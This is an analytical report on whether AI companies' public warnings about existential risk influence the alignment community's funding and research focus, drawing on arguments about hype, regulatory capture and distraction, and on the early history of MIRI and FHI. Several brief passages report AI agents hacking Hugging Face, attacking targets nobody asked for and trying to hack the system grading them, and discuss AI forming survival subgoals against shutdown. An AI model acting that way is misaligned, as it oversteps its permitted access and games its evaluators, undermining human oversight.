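# Do AI companies' public warnings about AI risk shape the alignment community's funding and attention?

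## What the question asks and who is involved

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn in public that the technology could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently and severely worse off. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A field of researchers and nonprofits, much of it dependent on donations, works on preventing this. Critics argue that the warnings, which many of them consider marketing, fill the news with talk of catastrophe and so bring money and recruits to the people who study it.

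This question is about the effects of companies' warnings. The long dispute over whether executives mean what they say does not settle it, because a warning's sincerity does not determine whether it influences donors.

### The parties

The most relevant AI companies here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which often dissents from the others' warnings. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was among them, while Meta's leaders rarely addressed extreme risks and argued harder against them than anyone else at a major company. The tone of warnings can also change over time. In its November edition the Future of Life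 Institute (2025) observed that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and once spoke of "lights out for all of us", appeared to have tempered his warnings. Readers also disagree about how strong the warnings are. Nolan thought Anthropic's prospectus held perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before a listing, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the same document mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down.

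The alignment community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, advocates and funders who work on keeping advanced AI under control and in line with human interests. Some of them work inside the AI companies, and others work outside them, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. When a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Redwood had received a $36 million grant in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another large donor, Jaan Tallinn, made his fortune at Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer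 (2026), which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell the parties apart.

Advocacy groups try to influence governments and the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Opposing political spending groups, backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, call safety advocates "doomers". The press reports on all of these groups to the public, as do many bloggers close to the alignment community.

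### Why anyone worries

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. The argument for taking this risk seriously with AI starts with an ordinary engineering difficulty called the alignment problem, in which a system meets the goal its developer specified without doing what the developer wanted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of a program trained to score points in a racing game, which learned to circle endlessly instead of trying to win. In a narrow system the damage stays small. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, argues that a generally intelligent system would form its own subgoals while pursuing the goal people gave it. He considers control over its surroundings a dangerous subgoal and survival the most dangerous, because people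 who might switch the system off could prevent it from achieving that subgoal. Many researchers outside the companies share the worry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

Brookings wanted policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. Part of its reasoning has held up poorly. In July 2025 it saw no sign that AI agents could soon do AI research, but in September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. Its other argument, that limited resources should go to present harms first, does not depend on that forecast.

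### Four links

Taken apart, the critics' claim has four links.

1. AI companies shape what the public hears about AI.
2. The coverage draws attention to catastrophic risk in particular.
3. The attention brings donations to the alignment community.
4. Donations and attention steer what the community works on.

The whole claim is true only if all four links hold. If each were 80% likely to be true, and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The size of the effect also shrinks with each link. To use invented figures, if companies prompted half of all coverage of AI catastrophe, and that coverage accounted for a tenth of donations, company statements would account for a twentieth of donations. More examples of executives in the headlines would not be evidence for the later links.

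AI companies have issued many public warnings about AI risk. In January 2026 Amodei gave reporters a 38-page essay before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as "Anthropic's warning to the world". In September he published another, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes with some suspicion that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

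Another case from the same month is harder to classify. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view. Existential fears "broke containment" that week, in the words of Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), and even the singer Sheryl Crow joined in. Anthropic did not issue the warning, and Coxon was accusing Anthropic, but his old job was surely part of why reporters listened. Any count of company-driven coverage will therefore depend on whether it includes Coxon.

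The effect of attention on donations is harder to observe. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago because a small probability of an enormous outcome seemed to justify it, though people found the interest "really weird" at the time. He also said that one reason Coefficient does not spend more on American democracy is that the cause is less neglected. A funder that looks for neglected causes might respond to publicity by giving less. Berger is describing his own organisation's motives, and smaller donors may behave differently.

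In the handbook chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, Campos and Schiff find that philanthropy in this area is unusually focused on technical problems at the expense of social ones. This is consistent with donors steering what researchers work on, but equally consistent with donors seeking out and funding researchers who already do technical work.

### Three things people call attention

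People arguing about this question often switch between meanings of "attention". The word can mean news coverage, measured by counting articles or airtime; public concern, measured with polls; or researchers' working time, which shows up in publications, hiring and their own accounts of how they spend their weeks.

A rise in news coverage, in public concern or in the time researchers spend on alignment is not evidence of a rise in the other two. People can read many articles about extinction and worry about their electricity bills instead. Researchers can spend ten years on alignment while newspapers ignore the subject, as the field's early members did. Politicians' attention is also separate. Brookings noted that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, and Redwood received its $36 million grant that November. One grant isn't a trend, but it is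 a reason not to assume that funding follows what policymakers are discussing. The four-link claim requires news coverage to cause concern among donors, and then requires their money, or the concern itself, to change how researchers use their time.

### The speech route and the wealth route

Companies can influence the alignment community in two ways that critics often run together.

In the speech route, company statements reach donors and researchers through news and public opinion. For example, someone might have read the Axios story in January 2026, got scared, and sent $100 to an alignment nonprofit.

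The wealth route runs from company shares or budgets directly to grants and salaries, without depending on public opinion. For example, OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on the alignment of superhuman systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites those grants alongside Coefficient's as evidence that the extinction argument now governs how resources are allocated. That may be true, but we can learn very little about how headlines affect funding from grants a company pays out of its own budget.

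Far more money could soon come through the wealth route. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company matches employees' gifts of stock, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Most of this money has yet to reach charities. Many employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share. Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund with 5% of its stock, but Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that the company mentions AI's effects on jobs as one possible use and will continue much of its safety research in-house. Company money also goes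 to people who do not fear extinction. Brookings, for example, discloses that Meta is an unrestricted donor and says that no donation influenced its authors' findings.

The two routes should produce different patterns of giving. If wealth is the main influence, giving should follow share prices and the dates on which staff may sell, and most donors should have ties to the companies. If speech matters, heavy news coverage should also bring in donors without such ties. An Anthropic employee who gives to alignment research after a month of frightening news fits both explanations, and there are likely to be many such donors, which makes the two routes hard to tell apart.

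### Rival explanations

Besides company wealth, another alternative to the speech route is that the community influenced the companies. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 between Amodei, the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Katja Grace, in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, recalls about twenty people in the South Bay, near San Francisco, who worried about AI in 2009. Together with the early investments by Moskovitz and Tallinn, this suggests that the alignment community helped to make at least one of the companies that now issue the warnings. A reader commenting on Grace's post replies that although nobody "invented" AI risk for hype, somebody may still be "using" it for that. So this history helps explain where the idea came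 from, but not what sustains the money now.

Some of the community's opponents also reverse the order, arguing that the donations came first and the attention followed. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion in spending on AI risk to a handful of donors. Like the critics' version, this claim needs proof that the money changed what the public thinks, rather than merely paying for groups that already agreed with a worried public.

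Company warnings and the alignment community's funding and attention may also have a common cause, which could make them rise together even if neither affected the other. Progress in AI is the obvious candidate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for its warning: the acceleration of AI progress since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Berger told Smith that the last couple of years of AI progress had made Coefficient's early bets look "quite prescient". The Hugging Face attack also gave Redwood work to do, so the same incident helped prompt a company's warning and made a donor-supported nonprofit seem more valuable. If donations to alignment research rose that autumn, the increase would have come just after Amodei's essay, but it might have been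 just as large without the essay.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments address the common-cause problem most directly, because researchers randomly assign who reads a warning. But their participants are rarely the few very rich donors the field depends on. Other evidence is more directly about those donors but lacks random assignment.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
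|---|---|---|
| Arguments from incentives | Who would gain from warnings, and what they would then be likely to do | Whether any of the four links holds in fact |
| Historical record | Whether the worry and its first funders came before the companies | What sustains the field today |
| Grant records | Who paid whom, when and for what | Why the donor gave; private gifts |
| Changes after news events | Whether concern or donations rise after headlines | Whether the headline or the event behind it caused the rise |
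| Studies of news coverage | Whom reporters quote and which risks they cover | What readers make of it, and whether they give |
| Experiments | Whether a warning changes people's views or small gifts | Whether large donors respond in the same way, and for how long |
| Surveys and publication counts | What researchers believe and work on | What led them there |
| Case reports | That a company, funder or journalist did a particular thing at least once | How common it is |

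## Who would gain from warnings of catastrophe: the arguments and their predictions

Critics say that warnings of AI catastrophe advertise AI products, win rules that protect the leading firms, divert attention from present harms, and bring nonprofits donations and headlines. Only the claim about nonprofits directly concerns the alignment community's funding. The other three suggest why a company might issue warnings and why it might choose catastrophe as the subject, but a company could profit from its warnings without any more money going to alignment nonprofits.

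### Warnings as advertising

"If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," wrote Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that because AI is very expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, the investment pays off only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives. In his view, they will do that only if they think the technology is extremely powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the species. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the industry, told the BBC that the warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

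The argument assumes that a dangerous product must be a capable one, which is open to question. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in their philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, that some of the scenarios involve people using fairly ordinary AI to make biological weapons. An AI model could be good enough for that and still be bad at everyday tasks such as email.

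It also assumes that the public believes the companies. Critics of technology may unintentionally encourage that belief. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that accepts, and so spreads, a seller's inflated account of what a technology can do. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, applies the idea to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Campaigners who attack the software as dangerously perceptive support the manufacturers' claim that it works, which may speed its spread into sectors where the law does not protect people from it. If Vinsel is right, an alignment nonprofit that repeats a company's account of its model gives the company free publicity.

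Companies also supply material for frightening stories about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces one such story about GPT-4 to the model's system card, a document in which the developer describes a model's training, failures and safety breaches. OpenAI's account of the incident left out the human prompts and interventions. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories perhaps because they are the best possible advertising.

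The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that fear wins more business than it loses. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, grew roughly eightfold in value in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had never worried about the technology. Meta and Amazon also prospered while their leaders dismissed the danger. Investors will therefore fund AI without hearing that it could cause extinction. This evidence applies better to today than to the industry's early years, when OpenAI had no product to sell and talk of a world-changing danger might have helped it attract backers and engineers.

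Serazio's own research also raises a difficulty. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance in the messages they pay for. Executives' interviews may convey AI's power while the commercials make it feel safe, but advertisers would choose the same themes if talk of extinction put customers off.

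Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, wrote that what Anthropic told investors in its prospectus differed from its other rhetoric, and he had complained that the prospectus played down the danger. The hype argument predicts the opposite, since a prospectus is where a company most wants to sell. But lawyers write prospectuses largely to limit liability, so I would not expect one to read like an advertisement.

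Anthropic's initial public offering is also inconclusive. It took place on 19 November, after months of public alarm, and In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* described it as the largest ever. The warnings did not scare investors away, but the company's revenue and models alone could explain their enthusiasm.

### Warnings as a way to win favourable rules

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. According to Alexander, it is the most popular cynical explanation. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accused executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic over AI" in the weeks before Anthropic's listing. He argued that the companies were probably unprofitable and faced fierce competition from each other and from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Such a firm would like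 rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. The argument also has supporters on the right. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, presented Anthropic's listing as the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules in the company's favour.

Stoller's point about the competition is well supported. His argument is weaker in assuming that frightened voters would lead to rules that suit the company. People who believe a product may kill them have little reason to settle for a licensing scheme, and may want the product banned. Swoboda and colleagues call warning of catastrophe a risky strategy because it would probably make the public and policymakers more concerned and bring more regulation now. Alexander says that if the alleged corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

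If a warning raises a company's value by a fraction *g* and raises the probability that the government shuts the company down by *p*, the company gains on average only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. When both numbers are small, this means roughly that *g* must be larger than *p*. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% gain is $15 billion, and about one extra percentage point of shutdown risk cancels it. An executive who thinks a shutdown is practically impossible would still expect the company to gain, so the reply holds only for companies that expect governments to act on the warnings.

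The companies' lobbying is more informative than their speeches. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might burden the state's AI companies. If the companies were warning of catastrophe to get rules about it, their opposition to this bill is odd. A defender of the capture argument can answer that companies want rules they have written themselves, and that someone else wrote this bill. That is possible, but the defender then has to specify in advance which rules the companies would welcome.

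After Stoller first published his essay, Amodei called for slowing the development of powerful models, and Altman said it would be ill-advised for OpenAI to go public at that moment. Stoller's editors added a note saying his central point was unchanged, because the companies were still asking to set the rules. If calls for restraint and a rush to market both count as support for the capture argument, the argument makes no prediction about either.

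Capture can also happen without anyone intending it, if sincere advocates help to pass a law that entrenches the biggest companies. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought much about how capture might make extinction more likely.

### Warnings as a distraction

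The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from harms AI causes now. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with earlier industries. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to bad scientific news by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He thinks AI companies instead talk about enormous future harms so that present ones look small.

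His evidence is a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

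ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of this sequence. Its fluent essays could have made politicians both more afraid of AI and more eager to have an AI industry, which would explain von der Leyen's behaviour without any strategy. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and military AI, while the executives get rich. Bender's list of neglected harms includes environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

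Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
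|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could support work on both kinds of harm |
| Executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 extinction statement | Unlikely; executives already had power and money | Possibly, but other industries do the same |
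| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful; OpenAI allegedly used contracts to stop staff raising risks with regulators | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not; Newsom signed bills on deepfakes | Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

So they reject the causal claims but accept that some distraction is possible, in principle and in practice. They also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity. Citing a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, they report that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew and that organisations working on it kept their funding.

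I find the paper's treatment of investment persuasive, but its treatment of corporate framing much less so. Its examples date from 2024 or earlier, and Amodei has since published long essays about future dangers, so it would be hard to say now that there is little sign of companies steering the debate that way. One governor's signatures and vetoes are also weak evidence about politicians in general. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's main authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That does not make the reasoning wrong, but critics would surely mention it if an AI company's employee had written a paper clearing the company.

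Whether total attention is fixed matters little for the alignment community's funding. If extinction stories displace stories about biased software, alignment gains at the expense of other causes, but it may gain just as much without hurting them if the stories add to a growing total.

### Warnings as fundraising

According to the fundraising argument, which applies the same suspicion to nonprofits, dramatic claims bring coverage and coverage brings donations, so the groups that make the most dramatic claims grow fastest. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* covers the link between dramatic claims and coverage. It criticizes the pause letter for offering rhetorical questions in place of evidence, and says that having "no evidence and no nuance is extremely convenient" for people whose goal is to attack a technology.

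Dramatic statements plausibly get coverage. One speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* describes a journalist who sees a big statement from Sam Altman, wants clicks, and spreads the hype whether or not Altman was sincere. Kayser-Bril similarly suspects that politicians and reporters found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

The claim that coverage leads to donations is much weaker. A nonprofit supported by thousands of small donors might well depend on publicity. But the alignment community relies heavily on a few very rich people, and publicity might even put off Coefficient, which prefers neglected causes. A public demand to halt AI development is also unlikely to appeal to donors who hold shares in AI companies. A nonprofit could still use its press coverage to show such donors that it has influence. In that case coverage would affect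 which nonprofit gets the money without increasing the total. Critics who watched one well-known group grow could easily mistake this for growth of the whole field.

The argument also applies to the people who make it. The Intercept, which published Lennard's article, asks its readers for donations, and AlgorithmWatch is a nonprofit too. Articles accusing rich executives of a cynical scare campaign presumably attract readers and supporters. If an interest in attention discredited a claim, it would discredit these critics' claims as well as those of the alignment nonprofits.

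### Motive and effect

The hype, capture and distraction arguments usually come with the claim that companies warn because they benefit from it. Alexander replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that the executives who now give warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. His best examples are people who risked or gave up money for their opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although it could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, another of his examples, worked at Google until he quit in 2023, so he was less of an outsider than Alexander implies. The sacrifices of people who left are also weak evidence about the motives of the executives who stayed and kept their shares.

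Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving the warnings are sincere, but says their sincerity is no reason to believe them. He thinks they belong to a close-knit subculture that has convinced itself of the danger. Serazio holds that the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, so his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying either. Coxon wrote that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". He may have been right about his colleagues' beliefs and still have given the company valuable publicity.

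A company can sincerely believe a warning that helps sell its product, and even a cynical warning can be true. If a tobacco executive had exaggerated the danger of cigarettes in 1953 to spite a competitor, the executive would still have been right that cigarettes kill people.

Motive helps predict when companies will warn. An executive who warns for profit should go quiet when warnings could hurt the company, such as when a serious bill is before a legislature, and speak up when there is something to sell. A frightened executive's warnings should track the evidence of danger, even when that is bad for business. Most executives probably have both motives, which makes single cases hard to interpret. Two decisions to withhold a model, made seven years apart, show this difficulty.

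### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. The company published a much smaller version and samples of the full model's writing.

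If the delay was marketing, we would expect impressive samples, a lot of publicity, and a release once OpenAI had something to gain from it. If it was caution, we would expect OpenAI to name specific harms, look for them during the delay, and release the model when it found none or when withholding it became pointless. If it was both, we would expect real testing and an announcement that made the company look good.

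The announcement contains evidence for each reading. OpenAI chose the samples by hand but disclosed this, and it said that the model produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar topics. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work and said it was not sure its decision was right. It asked governments to monitor AI more systematically, and it told readers excited about working on such models that it was hiring.

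Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and shared the full model with outside partners. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that when partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had meanwhile published larger models, so in November it released the full model to the public.

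Outsiders disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, while *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release without claiming to know the answer.

I think a mix of marketing and caution best explains OpenAI's announcement. Marketing alone does not explain why OpenAI paid for months of misuse research and then released the model for free. Caution explains why it initially withheld the model, but a company that was only cautious could have kept the model secret. OpenAI went public because it wanted a debate about what AI researchers should publish, which is a sensible reason but also flatters the company. Amodei co-wrote the announcement, and Alexander describes him in those years as constantly insisting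 that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

The GPT-2 announcement warned about spam and fake news and did not mention extinction. Some people cite it as an early example of doom marketing, but spam and fake news are the kind of present harms that critics want companies to discuss.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, with far more at stake commercially. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of a large increase in the model's capabilities. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that access went instead to Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies. The members were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers found them.

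*Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, a summary by the consultancy DataNorth, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

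Anyone who saw this as marketing in April should have predicted an expensive public version fairly soon, once everyone had heard how powerful the model was. Those who saw it as caution should have expected defenders to get access first and the public version to have restrictions that annoyed customers. Both sets of predictions came true, as the mixed view implied they would.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that Anthropic was launching Fable 5, a public version built on the model it had called too disruptive for general use less than three months earlier. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. Its safeguards passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work. A small group of cyberdefenders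 and infrastructure providers received a less restricted version.

The speed is weaker evidence of marketing than it looks, because Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on building adequate safeguards. The price is also ambiguous evidence, because more capable models often cost more to run and Anthropic's head of product management argued that customers would pay less per completed task.

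The safeguards also intercept requests connected with distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. This is a smaller detail, but it seems more telling to me. Unlike blocking hackers, which protects the public, blocking distillation mainly protects Anthropic's lead. The company put both in the same system, which is roughly what I would expect from people who worry about danger and also run a business.

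Like the GPT-2 announcement, the Mythos decision was mainly a response to a near-term danger, so it is weak evidence for the claim that companies use distant threats to hide present ones. The company's $4 million gift, which came with a warning about AI, went to open-source security groups and did not depend on headlines to persuade donors. A company can therefore fund safety work alongside a warning without increasing alignment nonprofits' funding.

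### What the arguments predict

People worried about AI before the companies existed, so the companies did not invent the fear. If they amplified it for profit, warnings of extinction should have multiplied when the companies had products to sell or feared legislation, and most of the alignment community's donors should have arrived afterwards.

If the fundraising argument is right, grant records should show total giving rising after periods of heavy coverage, including among donors without ties to the companies. It would count against the argument if the records showed the same few funders giving regardless of coverage.

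If the distraction claim is right, news outlets should publish fewer stories about bias, labour and surveillance as they publish more about extinction. A fall in those stories' share of coverage would not be enough to support the claim, because their share could shrink just because total coverage grew. If companies set the agenda, their executives and staff should also be the main sources for stories about catastrophe, ahead of academics and nonprofits.

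Experiments can test how a warning affects the people who read it. If the hype argument is right, readers should think the product more capable and be more willing to buy it or invest in it. If the distraction claim is right, they should care less about present harms. The fundraising argument predicts larger donations to alignment nonprofits, and the capture argument predicts support for rules that leave the biggest companies in business. If readers instead ask the government to shut those companies down, warning the public about extinction is a poor way to protect an AI company.

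## The historical record: who raised AI risk first and who paid for it

The idea that machines might escape human control is older than any AI company. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine cleverer than people would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Neither man raised money to work on the problem, and the first organisation that did began with almost the opposite aim.

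### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, in July 2000. Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded it and provided its first funding. The founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky looked into this assumption and concluded that he had been completely wrong. The institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003, years before DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading AI companies, was founded in 2010.

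The institute had few early donors. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in donations from others in the winter of 2005–06. His foundation went on to give a total of about $1.6 million, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show contributions of $756,000 in 2010 and $1.2 million in 2014. AI companies' warnings can hardly explain gifts made before those companies existed.

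Some people who now comment on the dispute are also on MIRI's donor list. Scott Siskind, who as Scott Alexander wrote the defence of the alignment community discussed above, gave $45,500, and Zvi Mowshowitz gave $25,010. MIRI classes both as past contributors, meaning they have given less than $500 since spring 2021. They believed the argument long before it made headlines, but they are not neutral observers of the nonprofits.

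### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was writing about existential risk by 2001. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift at the time, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats a story that Oxford seated the two men together at a dinner for big donors, though the details are hazy. Martin's view that humanity faced a "make or break century" suited Bostrom, but Martin was not paying for AI research in particular. FHI spent much of its first few years on the ethics of human enhancement.

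In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, recalls that staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. So funders did influence what this part of the community worked on, as the fourth link in the critics' argument requires, but at that time they were drawing researchers away from existential risk.

AI became a main subject at FHI around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). It was a bestseller, and Sandberg says FHI's funding rose substantially after its success. From 2005 to 2016 the institute had received roughly £4.2 million, about 60% of it from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) then gave it £1.6 million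 in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second grant being about three times FHI's total funding for its first eleven years. Members of the public also began to send small donations.

This is decent evidence that publicity can bring money to the field, though one large funder accounts for most of the increase and may have had other reasons to give. The publicity was also for a philosopher's book, not a company's warning. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of the big grant went unspent. Despite its funding, FHI closed in April 2024, less than a year after company leaders signed the extinction statement.

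### Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy

Jaan Tallinn became interested in AI risk around 2009 by reading Yudkowsky's essays. He has personally given MIRI $1.6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes his money, has given it another $3.4 million. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. The institute's other founders included the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, who became a researcher at DeepMind. Volunteers ran the institute at first.

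In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and afterwards Elon Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. MIRI had raised half that amount in the previous five years. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed. He was already persuaded before the conference. He had publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers. The press coverage came after the gift. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) lists articles about it in *Wired*, TechCrunch, the *Christian Science Monitor* and several other outlets.

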